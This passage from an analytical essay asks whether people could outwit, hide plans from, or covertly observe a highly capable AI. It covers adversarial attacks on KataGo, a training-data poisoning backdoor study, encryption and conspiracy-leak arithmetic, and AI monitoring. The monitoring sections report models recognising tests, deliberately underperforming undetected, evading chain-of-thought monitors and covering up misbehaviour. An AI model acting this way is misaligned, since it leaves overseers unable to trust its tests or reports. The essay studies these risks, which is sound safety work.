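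AISI's test was easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and one Windows protection, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The simulated company had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. However, AISI considers the results a conservative estimate of what the two models can do.

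Current systems meet the premise about numbers fairly well, at least for tasks of this kind. At $168 a run, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000, and the main limit is hardware. Current systems also meet the premise about speed, since AISI judged that Mythos Preview could carry out attacks that would take human professionals days. The tests don't measure coordination among many copies. Real incidents, covered in a later section, provide better evidence on that.

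The models' foresight is harder to judge. On Zero Energy they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which takes planning over many hours. But no opponent on the ranges planned against them. In The Last Ones there was no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model had no reason to think about how a defender would respond.

AISI measured attack rather than defence. A model that can find an unplanned route through a hardened network could presumably search its own network and close such routes before a human attacker finds them. That would be a real obstacle to a covert operation, though any weakness the model could not see would remain.

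### A strong program with a blind spot

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player who completely surrounds a group of enemy stones captures it. KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any human professional. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and its search looks ahead through possible continuations. KataGo learned by playing an enormous number of games against itself.

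Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Their program played against frozen copies of KataGo, which could not learn from the games, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. This kind of training rewards a program for whatever leads its particular opponent to make mistakes, whether or not it is good Go.

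The first program Wang and colleagues produced won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, when the scoring rules for computer Go put KataGo behind. After they added a simple rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, the program lost all of 1,000 games. They then trained another program against the repaired KataGo.

The new program gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures all of it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo at 4,096 "visits", which means KataGo examined about that many positions before each move. At that setting KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More searching helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

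For most of a typical game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. Often the estimate drops sharply only one move before KataGo loses the ring of stones.

The attacking program loses to human amateurs at Go, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A ranking by general strength would place the attacking program near the bottom and would not predict its wins against KataGo at the top.

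People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author, learned it by studying the attacking program's games. Playing without a computer's help on a public server, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage that would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

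However, a machine did most of the work of finding the weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited it. The attackers were weaker than KataGo at Go but had plenty of resources. They used a learning program and about 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of the program's practice games from positions in which the ring trick was under way. By May 2023, the new version could beat the original attacker in all 50 of their games at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the repaired versions, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different form of the same trick.

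Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether three better defences would hold in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They had good reason for optimism, because an attacker in Go can only place stones or pass, and human players can explain to a novice how to avoid losing the ring.

The first defence was Wu's method, in its later and more thorough versions. In the second, an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The third defence changed the type of neural network, in case the old type was the cause of the weakness. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining small neighbourhoods and might therefore fail to recognise a large ring. The replacement was a Go program trained from scratch using a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. This program won two of three games against professionals.

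All three defences failed against attackers that trained specifically to beat them.

| Defence | Search by the defender (visits per move) | Games the newly trained attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

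After the arms race, KataGo could beat every attacker from the earlier rounds but often lost to the last one, which used about a quarter as much computing as the defence. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% of its games when KataGo searched 512 positions and 4% when it searched 4,096. The defences did make attacks less reliable and increase the computing they required.

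Nearly all the successful attacks were variations on the ring. Humans hardly notice the differences between them, but a version of KataGo that had learned to handle one variation could fail against another. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and can't legally take back what it needs. An attacker that exploited it won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

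*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), by Ju, Wu and colleagues, improved on the transformer result by alternating the two types of network inside one program. On 24 recorded games by the ring attacker, the measured probability of a successful attack fell from 70% to 24%. But the attacker in those games had trained against a different program. Tseng and colleagues had already found that defending against a fixed attack is fairly easy, so a fairer test would let a new attacker practise on the mixed network. The KataGo project switched to transformers in August 2026 because they play better for the same amount of computing, but its announcements include no results on the ring attack.

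### Average performance and worst-case security

Developers usually measure a system by its average performance in the situations it normally meets. Its worst-case performance is how well it does in the most damaging situation an attacker can bring about. If *s(x)* is the system's score in situation *x*, and *p(x)* is how often that situation occurs in ordinary use, the average is the sum of *p(x)s(x)* over all situations. The worst case is the lowest *s(x)* among the situations the attacker can bring about, however rarely they occur in ordinary use.

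Suppose KataGo misjudged a kind of position that arose in one ordinary game out of 100,000. It would lose at most one ordinary game in 100,000 because of the flaw, too few for anyone to notice in its rating. An opponent who could steer 97 of every 100 games into that kind of position would win those 97.

KataGo trained by playing against another KataGo with the same blind spot. Neither side played to capture a ring, so neither learned to protect one. Tseng and colleagues regard this as a likely cause of the flaw, now that a different type of network has failed in the same way. In an idealised version of self-play, where each side is rewarded for finding the other's flaws, the program ends up with a strategy that nobody can exploit.

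AISI's results are also averages over the tasks it chose. A model that solves 73% of expert puzzles has shown wide skill, but we can't infer from that figure how it would respond to an input designed to make it fail. This is a gap in the argument from capability. The chess beginner loses because he tries to outplay the program, whereas the Go attacker looks for a position where the program's skill doesn't apply.

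This evidence doesn't show that every capable system has an easily exploited weakness. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually fragile, though they chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. KataGo can't reason about why a weak player keeps letting it build a ring, but a more general system that could reason about its opponent's motives might play safe. Such a system would be harder to fool with this trick, but attackers would have more ways to target it because it accepts text, images and files as well as Go moves.

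### Poisoning a model before it becomes capable

An attacker can also act before the model becomes more capable than they are. In data poisoning, the attacker plants material in a model's training data to change its behaviour. Large language models learn from text that developers collect from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. The attacker only has to get a document past the developer's filters, at a stage when the model can't yet defend against it.

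*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether poisoning gets harder as models grow. Researchers used to assume that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

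The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They scaled the amount of training text in proportion to model size, and also tried half and twice that amount for the two smallest sizes. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the text. They repeated each combination three times, producing 72 models in all.

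The poison was supposed to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared, and behave normally otherwise. A hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off is called a backdoor. The researchers measured how much more unpredictable each model's output became after the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the increase passed a threshold.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier experiments had let the attacker supply 0.1% of the text, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

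Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in further experiments. In one, the trigger made an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. In another, they poisoned the later stage of training in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. With enough poisoned examples, the model complied with such requests after the trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

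The backdoor in the main experiment has a very narrow effect, which limits its use for sabotage. A model that prints nonsense after a rare phrase is a nuisance, but the owner can stop using it, and the attacker still has to get the phrase into its input. Nobody knows whether a more useful backdoor, such as one that makes an AI agent disobey its operator in a particular situation, would need more documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors survive developers' later safety training. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The largest model they tested is also small by 2026 standards.

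The developer also has an advantage here, because the attacker must choose the documents first and the developer can later inspect both the data and the finished model with whatever methods exist by then. Whether a foreign state could plant material inside a guarded project depends more on espionage than on statistics. But the study means developers can no longer assume that the size of a model's training data protects it from a small attacker.

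### What the Go attackers had

Someone plotting against a capable machine should not expect to win 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues' attacker could practice at length, and its frequent losses had no consequences. It had gone through 545 million training steps and needed another 168 million to win 47% of its games against the repaired KataGo, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website. The researchers also had their own copy of the target and could check how it would respond to any position.

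Without practice against a particular program, the attacker rarely beat it. The version that beat KataGo 97% of the time won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other very strong programs. Against the transformer program that Tseng and colleagues built later, it won 2.5%. With a 6.1% chance of winning each game, an attacker would have a 96% chance of winning at least one of 50 games, if the games were independent, but would fail about 94% of the time if it got only one attempt.

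Pelrine transferred the trick to other opponents better than the program did, and also beat Leela Zero. He understood why the ring worked and could adapt when an opponent played differently. Wang and colleagues infer that someone might develop an attack on a publicly available system and then use it on one they can't examine. A team facing a rogue AI could perhaps rehearse on a related model, if one existed, but it wouldn't know how similar the two were until it tried the attack.

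KataGo also did not learn from game to game while the attackers studied it, and about five months passed between the start of Wu's repair and the version that shut out the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defender might do better if it updated itself while an attacker was still probing. A capable machine that controlled its own training might do this in days, so an exploit could stop working within a week.

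KataGo also can't retaliate. It can't look up who is playing, refuse a game or threaten anyone, so an attacker risks only losing the game. Colossus might respond to a failed plot by destroying a city.

Having hundreds of millions of copies could help a machine find its own blind spots. Tseng and colleagues ran an arms race of nine rounds, in which finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. That many copies could run far more rounds. The researchers think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully secure, but nobody has yet shown this, even for a game with fixed rules.

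Karnofsky's argument therefore seems strongest for a long conflict, in which the machine survives the early attacks and learns from them. It is weaker for a first strike against a flaw the machine hasn't detected. To prepare such a strike, the attackers would probably need a good copy of the target, a lot of computing power and months of practice, and they would have to keep all of it secret from the machine.

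## Can people keep a plan secret from a system that watches them?

People can keep the words of a message secret from any eavesdropper, however capable, and there is a mathematical proof of this. Keeping a whole plan secret is much harder, because the plotters must also hide that they are in contact and must trust one another throughout the preparations.

### What encryption leaves in view

Encryption scrambles the content of a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of letters or numbers, can read it. It does much less to hide who contacts whom, when, from where, how often and at what length. Engineers call this information metadata, and they call drawing conclusions from it traffic analysis.

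A network can't deliver a message without some metadata, just as a postman can't deliver a sealed envelope without an address. According to *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026), encryption can't hide addresses, lengths and times because the network needs them to route data and control its flow.

An eavesdropper can learn a lot from encrypted messages without reading them. *Conformal Prediction for Offensive Security* (2026) gives the example of someone who sends bursts of encrypted messages late at night. An observer can guess that this person talks to particular people before bed, and over time can build up a picture of the person's sleep, social habits and perhaps closest friends. Similarly, six engineers who had never been in touch would give away their plot if they began messaging one another every evening.

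*The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* cites experiments in which programs identified the website someone was visiting with 91% to 95% accuracy, though only in closed tests, where the program chooses from a fixed list of sites. Another program looked for anonymised connections in real campus traffic. More than 93% of the connections it flagged were anonymised, even when ordinary connections outnumbered anonymised ones by a thousand to one. Using an anonymity tool may therefore draw attention to plotters.

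These figures may not carry over to other networks. *Behavioral Information Leakage in Darknet Traffic* (2026) cites surveys which found that such programs depend heavily on their training data and generalise weakly from one network to another. A system that watched the same people for years would have less trouble with this, because it could train on their traffic.

Plotters can hide some of the pattern by padding their messages with meaningless data to disguise the length. *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* (2024) points out that TLS 1.3, a standard for encrypting web traffic, allows padding but doesn't guarantee protection against traffic analysis. Plotters can also use Tor, which passes each message through several relays so that no single relay knows the whole route. *A traffic analysis attack against Introduction Protocol and Onion Services* (2026) describes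 this as an obstacle for observers who can't see the whole network, but a sufficiently capable machine might be able to see most of it.

Some experimental messaging systems make everybody's traffic look the same, so that an observer can't tell who is talking to whom. In most of these systems, according to *Metadata-private Messaging without Coordination* (2025), users must agree to each conversation beforehand and carefully coordinate their messages. Plotters might accept that inconvenience, but the watcher could still see who had joined the system.

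People who meet in person instead of sending messages still create a pattern of movements. If the system watching them has access to cameras and phone locations, it can look for people who keep turning up in the same place, or whose phones all stay at home on the same evening.

### A cipher that no amount of intelligence can break

The one-time pad is a simple cipher. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the word MOVE, and they have already agreed on a random key, QXBT. Alice numbers the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message. If a total is above 25, she subtracts 26.

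| | 1st letter | 2nd letter | 3rd letter | 4th letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | M (12) | O (14) | V (21) | E (4) |
| Key | Q (16) | X (23) | B (1) | T (19) |
| What Alice sends | C (2) | L (11) | W (22) | X (23) |

Bob subtracts the key from CLWX and reads MOVE. An eavesdropper without the key can try all 456,976 possible keys. One of them produces MOVE, but KSWZ produces STAY, and Alice and Bob were equally likely to have picked either key. Every other four-letter string also comes from exactly one key, so the eavesdropper ends up with a list of all possible messages and no reason to prefer any of them.

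Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, published the general proof in 1949. Write *P(M)* for the probability that an eavesdropper gives to a message *M* before intercepting anything, and *P(M|C)* for the probability afterwards, when they have seen the scrambled text *C*. Bayes' rule gives

*P(M|C)* = *P(C|M)* × *P(M)* / *P(C)*.

Because the key is random, each message has the same 1 in 456,976 chance of turning into CLWX. *P(C|M)* therefore equals *P(C)*, the two cancel, and *P(M|C)* = *P(M)*. An eavesdropper who thought there was a 70% chance that the message was MOVE still thinks so after intercepting CLWX. More computing power doesn't help, because the scrambled text contains no information about which message Alice chose.

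The proof holds only if the key is truly random and at least as long as the message, Alice and Bob never reuse any part of it, and nobody else sees it.

Reusing a key can expose every message sent with it. Suppose Alice uses QXBT again the next day to send STAY, which becomes IQBR. The eavesdropper has watched the group move and guesses that the first message was MOVE. Subtracting MOVE from CLWX reveals the key, and subtracting the key from IQBR reveals STAY. Even without a guess, subtracting one scrambled message from the other removes the key and leaves the difference between the two originals.

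Generating a random key is also harder than it sounds. If Alice's computer generates the key from a formula, a watcher who works out the formula has the key. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a proposal for confining a superintelligence, acknowledges that the one-time pad failed in an unexpected way during the Second World War.

Alice and Bob also have to exchange the key unseen. If a camera records them copying it out, the cipher gives no protection. They need a new stretch of key for every message, so for a long correspondence they need either a large supply at the start or repeated meetings.

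Shannon's theorem covers what an eavesdropper learns from the scrambled text, but not what they already believe or what they can infer from the fact that Alice wrote to Bob. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites Nick Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence could work out a great deal from little evidence. Such a system might put the chance of MOVE at 99% before Alice had written anything.

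### Most people don't use one-time pads

Ordinary messaging apps rely on public-key encryption, which lets two strangers agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. It depends on the unproven assumption that some mathematical operations are much easier to do than to undo. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the result is hard for an ordinary computer.

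A machine much better than people at mathematics might find a way to break the encryption they use to keep a plan secret. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), a guest commentary, describes some early signs. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found new attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, one of them a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. In August 2026, researchers who acknowledged help from AI published an attack on McEliece, a public-key scheme that had survived for nearly fifty years. Their preliminary estimates put the computation needed to find a key below the security threshold set by NIST.

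According to the commentary, symmetric encryption, in which both people already hold the same key, is much safer than public-key encryption. Public-key schemes need problems with a special mathematical structure, and few are known. A symmetric cipher only has to scramble its input thoroughly, and there are many ways to do that. Plotters could therefore meet once, exchange a short key and use it for years. This is far more convenient than a one-time pad, but no proof like Shannon's guarantees its security.

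The planners would also have to consider later advances in decryption, because an eavesdropper can store messages now and read them when it has a better method. In a three-year plan, a breakthrough in the third year could expose every message stored since the first. A breakthrough after the attack had succeeded wouldn't help the target unless it could still recover.

### Alice, Bob and AIvan

In a 2025 paper, *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, RAND researchers Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater apply this kind of reasoning to a superintelligent opponent. They look for safeguards that depend on limits no intelligence can remove. Vermeer also wrote the study of global measures against a rogue AI. This paper is more about protecting infrastructure than helping plotters, but defenders and plotters need some of the same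 tools.

People trying to keep a plan secret from a machine can draw on three kinds of limit. The first is computational complexity, or how much work a problem takes. If a cipher has a 256-bit key and no shortcut exists, a machine testing a billion billion keys per second would need about 10⁵¹ years on average to find the right one. The second comes from information theory, which shows that no amount of work can break some ciphers, such as the one-time pad. The third is physical, since even a brilliant machine needs some way to reach a key written on paper in a safe.

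In Vermeer and Heitzenrater's example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan wants to intercept. At first AIvan can only find stored keys, and the defenders respond by moving the keys offline. As AIvan gains abilities, up to inventing new physics, the defenders add more layers of protection. They shield the equipment with Faraday cages, which block radio signals, and adopt ciphers designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad made from true randomness.

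Each layer makes AIvan spend more time, energy or computing power, and gives the defenders more chances to notice. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call their conclusion a hypothesis, want security engineers and AI researchers to test it, and don't claim that any of these defences would be perfect. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, a page on the same research programme, still includes the question of what practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system.

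According to *10 quick takes about AGI*, results in complexity theory are mostly about methods that solve every case of a problem as the cases get larger, but an attacker has to solve only one case, which might be easy. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that arguments from complexity ignore extra resources and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. These are good objections to the claim that complexity theory will keep AI weak. They also apply to some extent to public-key encryption, whose security depends on nobody finding a shortcut, but they don't apply to the one-time pad.

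Another reply is that the limits are real but too distant to matter. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than ours, and that an advantage in one or two respects may be decisive. A machine far from omnipotent could still read every message its opponents had failed to protect properly.

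*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND paper, makes the most practical criticism. It points out that several of the safeguards have already failed against human attackers. The Stuxnet malware crossed an air gap, reaching computers with no connection to an outside network. Manipulating the people who hold the keys gets around both Faraday cages and cryptography. The commentary also argues that repeated security reviews could take years, which defenders might not have if AI improved quickly, and that protecting all the world's weapons, food, water and power stations in this way probably isn't possible.

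That last difficulty matters less to a small group of plotters, who have only one plan to protect. But unlike AIvan's opponents, they can't openly build shielded rooms or order special equipment.

### People as side channels

A side channel is a route to protected information that bypasses the protection. For example, a power meter can be a side channel if changes in a computer's electricity use reveal what it is calculating. A person who knows the plan can also be one, which is why insiders at AI companies are valuable to spies.

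*Ember* (2026) describes an encrypted messaging system and acknowledges that it can't stop two kinds of leak at the ends of a conversation. Malicious software on a phone can read a message while it is on the screen, and the person holding the phone can take a screenshot or forward the message. Even an unbreakable cipher can't prevent these leaks, because the recipient has to be able to read the message.

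A very capable machine might be able to talk people into betraying a secret. Pessimists often cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments, in which he played a confined superintelligence and tried to persuade another person to release him. He often succeeded, but not always. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and that a failed attempt may alert the defenders. They also suggest requiring several people to act together.

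One method is to split a secret so that no one person knows it. Suppose a digit of a vault's code is 7. One guard gets a random digit, say 4, and another gets 3, and they add the two to open the vault. Either guard's digit alone reveals nothing about the code, for the same reason that CLWX reveals nothing about MOVE. If a machine has to persuade three guards and has an independent 20% chance with each, its overall chance is 0.8%. RAND's paper concludes that such measures can leave AIvan with a "vanishingly small chance of success". The commentary's author hopes this is true but isn't sure.

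For plotters, this arithmetic is usually reversed. If three people each know the whole plan, the machine has to persuade only one of them. If its chance with each person is again 20%, its chance of persuading at least one is 49%. Adding a fourth person would raise that chance, although it would make the vault safer.

The task is also easier for the machine when it only wants information. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* treats the main question about manipulation as whether a machine can quickly turn persuasion into authority over something important. A bribed guard may still lack the authority to open the vault, but a bribed plotter needs no authority to reveal the plan.

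Plotters can divide the plan so that the person who buys the equipment doesn't know what it is for. But somebody has to put the parts together, and that person knows enough to betray everyone. A watcher that can see all the purchases may also be able to work out the plan from them.

### How large can a conspiracy be?

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to put numbers on the risk of betrayal. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that supposed plots such as a faked moon landing would have involved too many people to stay secret. His model assumes that each conspirator has a small, constant chance of giving the plot away, deliberately or by accident, and that one leak is enough to end it. If *N* people keep a secret for *t* years, and *p* is the chance that any one of them leaks it in a given year, the probability of exposure is

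*L* = 1 − e^(−*t*φ), where φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Here φ is the chance that at least one person leaks in a year, which the formula uses as the yearly rate of exposure.

Grimes estimated *p* from three real scandals. Edward Snowden exposed the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme after about six years. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, 25 years after penicillin had become the obvious treatment. Frederic Whitehurst exposed bad forensic science at the FBI six years after the Bureau learned of it. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of having come out by then, and solved the formula for *p*. PRISM gave the lowest figure, 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about four leaks per million people per year. The FBI case gave 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, about sixty times as high.

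For 10,000 people at the lower rate, φ is about 0.040. Three years make *t*φ equal to 0.12, and the chance of exposure is then 11.3%. The same calculation for a smaller group and for the higher rate gives these results:

| Leak rate per person per year | 100 people for three years | 10,000 people for three years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ (PRISM) | 0.12% | 11.3% |
| 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ (FBI) | 7.0% | 93.6% |

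Soon after publication, readers found an error. For groups that shrink as their members die, the paper showed the probability of exposure rising and then falling, which is impossible because a secret that has come out can't become secret again. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016) compared this to dead patients coming back to life. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced *t*φ with the integral of φ over time, which adds up the changing risk from year to year. When the group stays the same size, the integral equals *t*φ, so the figures in the table don't change.

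The formula also has the odd result that even a conspiracy of a billion people would have only a 95% chance of exposure after three years, because φ can never exceed 1. If we instead treat each year for each person as a separate chance to leak, the 93.6% in the table rises to more than 99.9%, while the other figures barely change.

The weakest part is the evidence for *p*. Martin Robbins objected in the same online discussion that nobody could derive a general rate from three cases, one of which differed from the others by a factor of more than fifty. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. Grimes also counted all 30,000 NSA employees as conspirators, although far fewer probably knew about PRISM. If only 3,000 did, the rate would be ten times as high. On the other hand, all three cases are secrets that came out, and the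 estimate would be lower if it could include conspiracies that never leaked.

### Leaks that never reach the newspapers

Grimes measured the time until the public found out, but a system that watches the conspirators could find out much sooner. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. The public learned about the problem in 1998, but anyone reading the Bureau's mail would have known years earlier. In the Tuskegee case, people raised ethical questions in the mid-1960s, before the public found out in 1972.

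We can roughly estimate the difference by supposing that a watcher had discovered the FBI's secret after one year instead of six. Grimes's method then gives a leak rate of about 2.4 × 10⁻³, almost ten times the original rate. For 100 people over three years, the chance of exposure rises from 7% to about 47%.

Grimes deliberately excluded discovery by outsiders, so his conspirators fail only if one of them lets something slip. Under surveillance, a group can also be exposed by its travel, its purchases or the timing of its messages, even if every member keeps quiet. The watcher doesn't need the kind of proof a newspaper would want. It can also look for the most indebted or resentful member and make them an offer. If somebody accepts, the others may never find out.

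Plotters who feared for their lives would probably be more careful than civil servants, and Grimes accepts that the leak rate varies with how much people have at stake. They would still do better to keep the group small. At the rate from the one-year FBI example, ten people would have about a 7% chance of a leak in three years. But ten people can't do much, and a plan like Forbin's three-year plan against Colossus would need many technicians.

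## Can people observe an AI system without its knowing?

The people who run an AI system can usually observe it without the system noticing. A model computes its output from the text it receives, and nothing in that text shows whether somebody saved a copy of the computation. Tests are much harder to conceal because the model reads them. If it recognises a test, it can behave well until the test is over. Outsiders can also see only what the developer lets them see.

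### What an observer can look at

A model's output is the simplest thing to observe. Anyone who uses a model can save its answers, and the model can't detect whether a person will read a particular answer later. But the model composes every word, so it controls its output more completely than anything else an observer might see.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read this text or have a second model search it for signs of trouble. The model can't detect whether anyone is reading, but it may have learned in training that developers read such text, and it could write with them in mind.

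As a model processes each word, it computes numbers called activations. A program on the same hardware can copy them without altering the calculation, so the model gets no signal that anyone is reading them. Activations should also be harder to falsify than text, because the model uses them to compute its output.

An agent, a model that can use tools such as a web browser, also leaves logs of the files it opens and the connections it makes. These logs record what it did, whatever reasons it gave. It can't easily notice or change a log on a machine it can't reach, but it may be able to edit one on a machine it controls. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, argued in October 2026 that developers should treat these monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

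Individual acts of observation are easier to hide than the existence of monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra, says that the company monitors complete records of what such models do internally, including their chains of thought. Later models may well learn of this monitoring from their training data, but they would not know from the announcement whether anyone would look closely at a particular run.

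### The trouble with a concealed test

A concealed test, like espionage, is informative only if the subject doesn't perform for the observer. A factory inspector who announces every visit learns only how the factory runs on inspection days. A model that recognises every test will still give accurate results if it behaves the same way in real use, but a tester who sees only good behaviour can't tell whether it does.

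Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of the situations it takes to be real, and never in one it recognises as a test. A tester runs 100 independent scenarios. If the model recognises none of them as tests, it has a 0.6% chance of getting through all 100 without misbehaving. That chance rises to 37% if the model has an 80% chance of recognising each test, and to about 90% if it has a 98% chance. The figures are invented, but they show that the better a model is at recognising tests, the less a clean record tells us about how it behaves in real situations.

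In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, measured evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. It rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, also gave evidence that this awareness makes models less likely to misbehave covertly. The researchers had trained models not to break rules in secret, and the training seemed to work well, but they couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

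Measurements like these probably understate the problem, because researchers often look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning, and a model can recognise a test without writing that down. In 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to PulseAugur, a news aggregator whose summaries are written by a language model, METR worried that evaluation awareness might be weakening Anthropic's assessment of the model.

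Tests can also miss misbehaviour when the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained to work on tasks for a long time. When staff began using it, they saw failures that pre-deployment tests had not caught, and the company paused access. OpenAI attributed the failures to the model's persistence, which gave it more chances to do something unwanted. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings tested.

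One remedy is to build the tests from real work. OpenAI ran Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may behave better, but it may also be better at recognising a simulation or avoiding flags, and the number of flags can't distinguish between these explanations.

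### Astra's written reasoning

OpenAI's own tests give some reason to worry about the flags. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI acknowledges "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought [CoT] monitorability" in its system card, the technical report it publishes with a model. Monitorability is how well a reader can detect a model's misbehavior from its written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

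The most serious results come from adversarial tests, in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors. Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Forkast, citing the system card, reports that a measure of how well the model can control its chain of thought rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. Greater control makes the chain of thought less reliable as evidence, though Forkast calls the increase an improvement.

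OpenAI stresses that a model that can evade a monitor when its developer tells it to may never try to otherwise. It adds that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides coded reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. If a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning, a monitor can still read that reasoning.

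That protection depends on how the model is built. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which can pass internal results through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work between one written word and the next. Safety experts told Fortune they feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until models reasoned in a way that nobody could read. They were not necessarily saying that it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Gizmodo points out that several OpenAI researchers had already co-written a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

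### Reading a concept before the model writes it

If the written reasoning becomes less useful, an observer can try to read the activations directly. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method for this, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), and applied it to the company's Claude models.

A Jacobian is a table of partial derivatives, which measure how much each output changes when one input changes slightly. If *h* is the list of activations at some point in the network and *y* is what the model then produces, the table's entries are ∂*yᵢ*/∂*hⱼ*. A single table would reflect one particular sentence, so the researchers average the effects over many contexts to show what an activation generally disposes the model to say, as Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*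 The lens can then pick out concepts that the model is ready to put into words, even if it doesn't say them.

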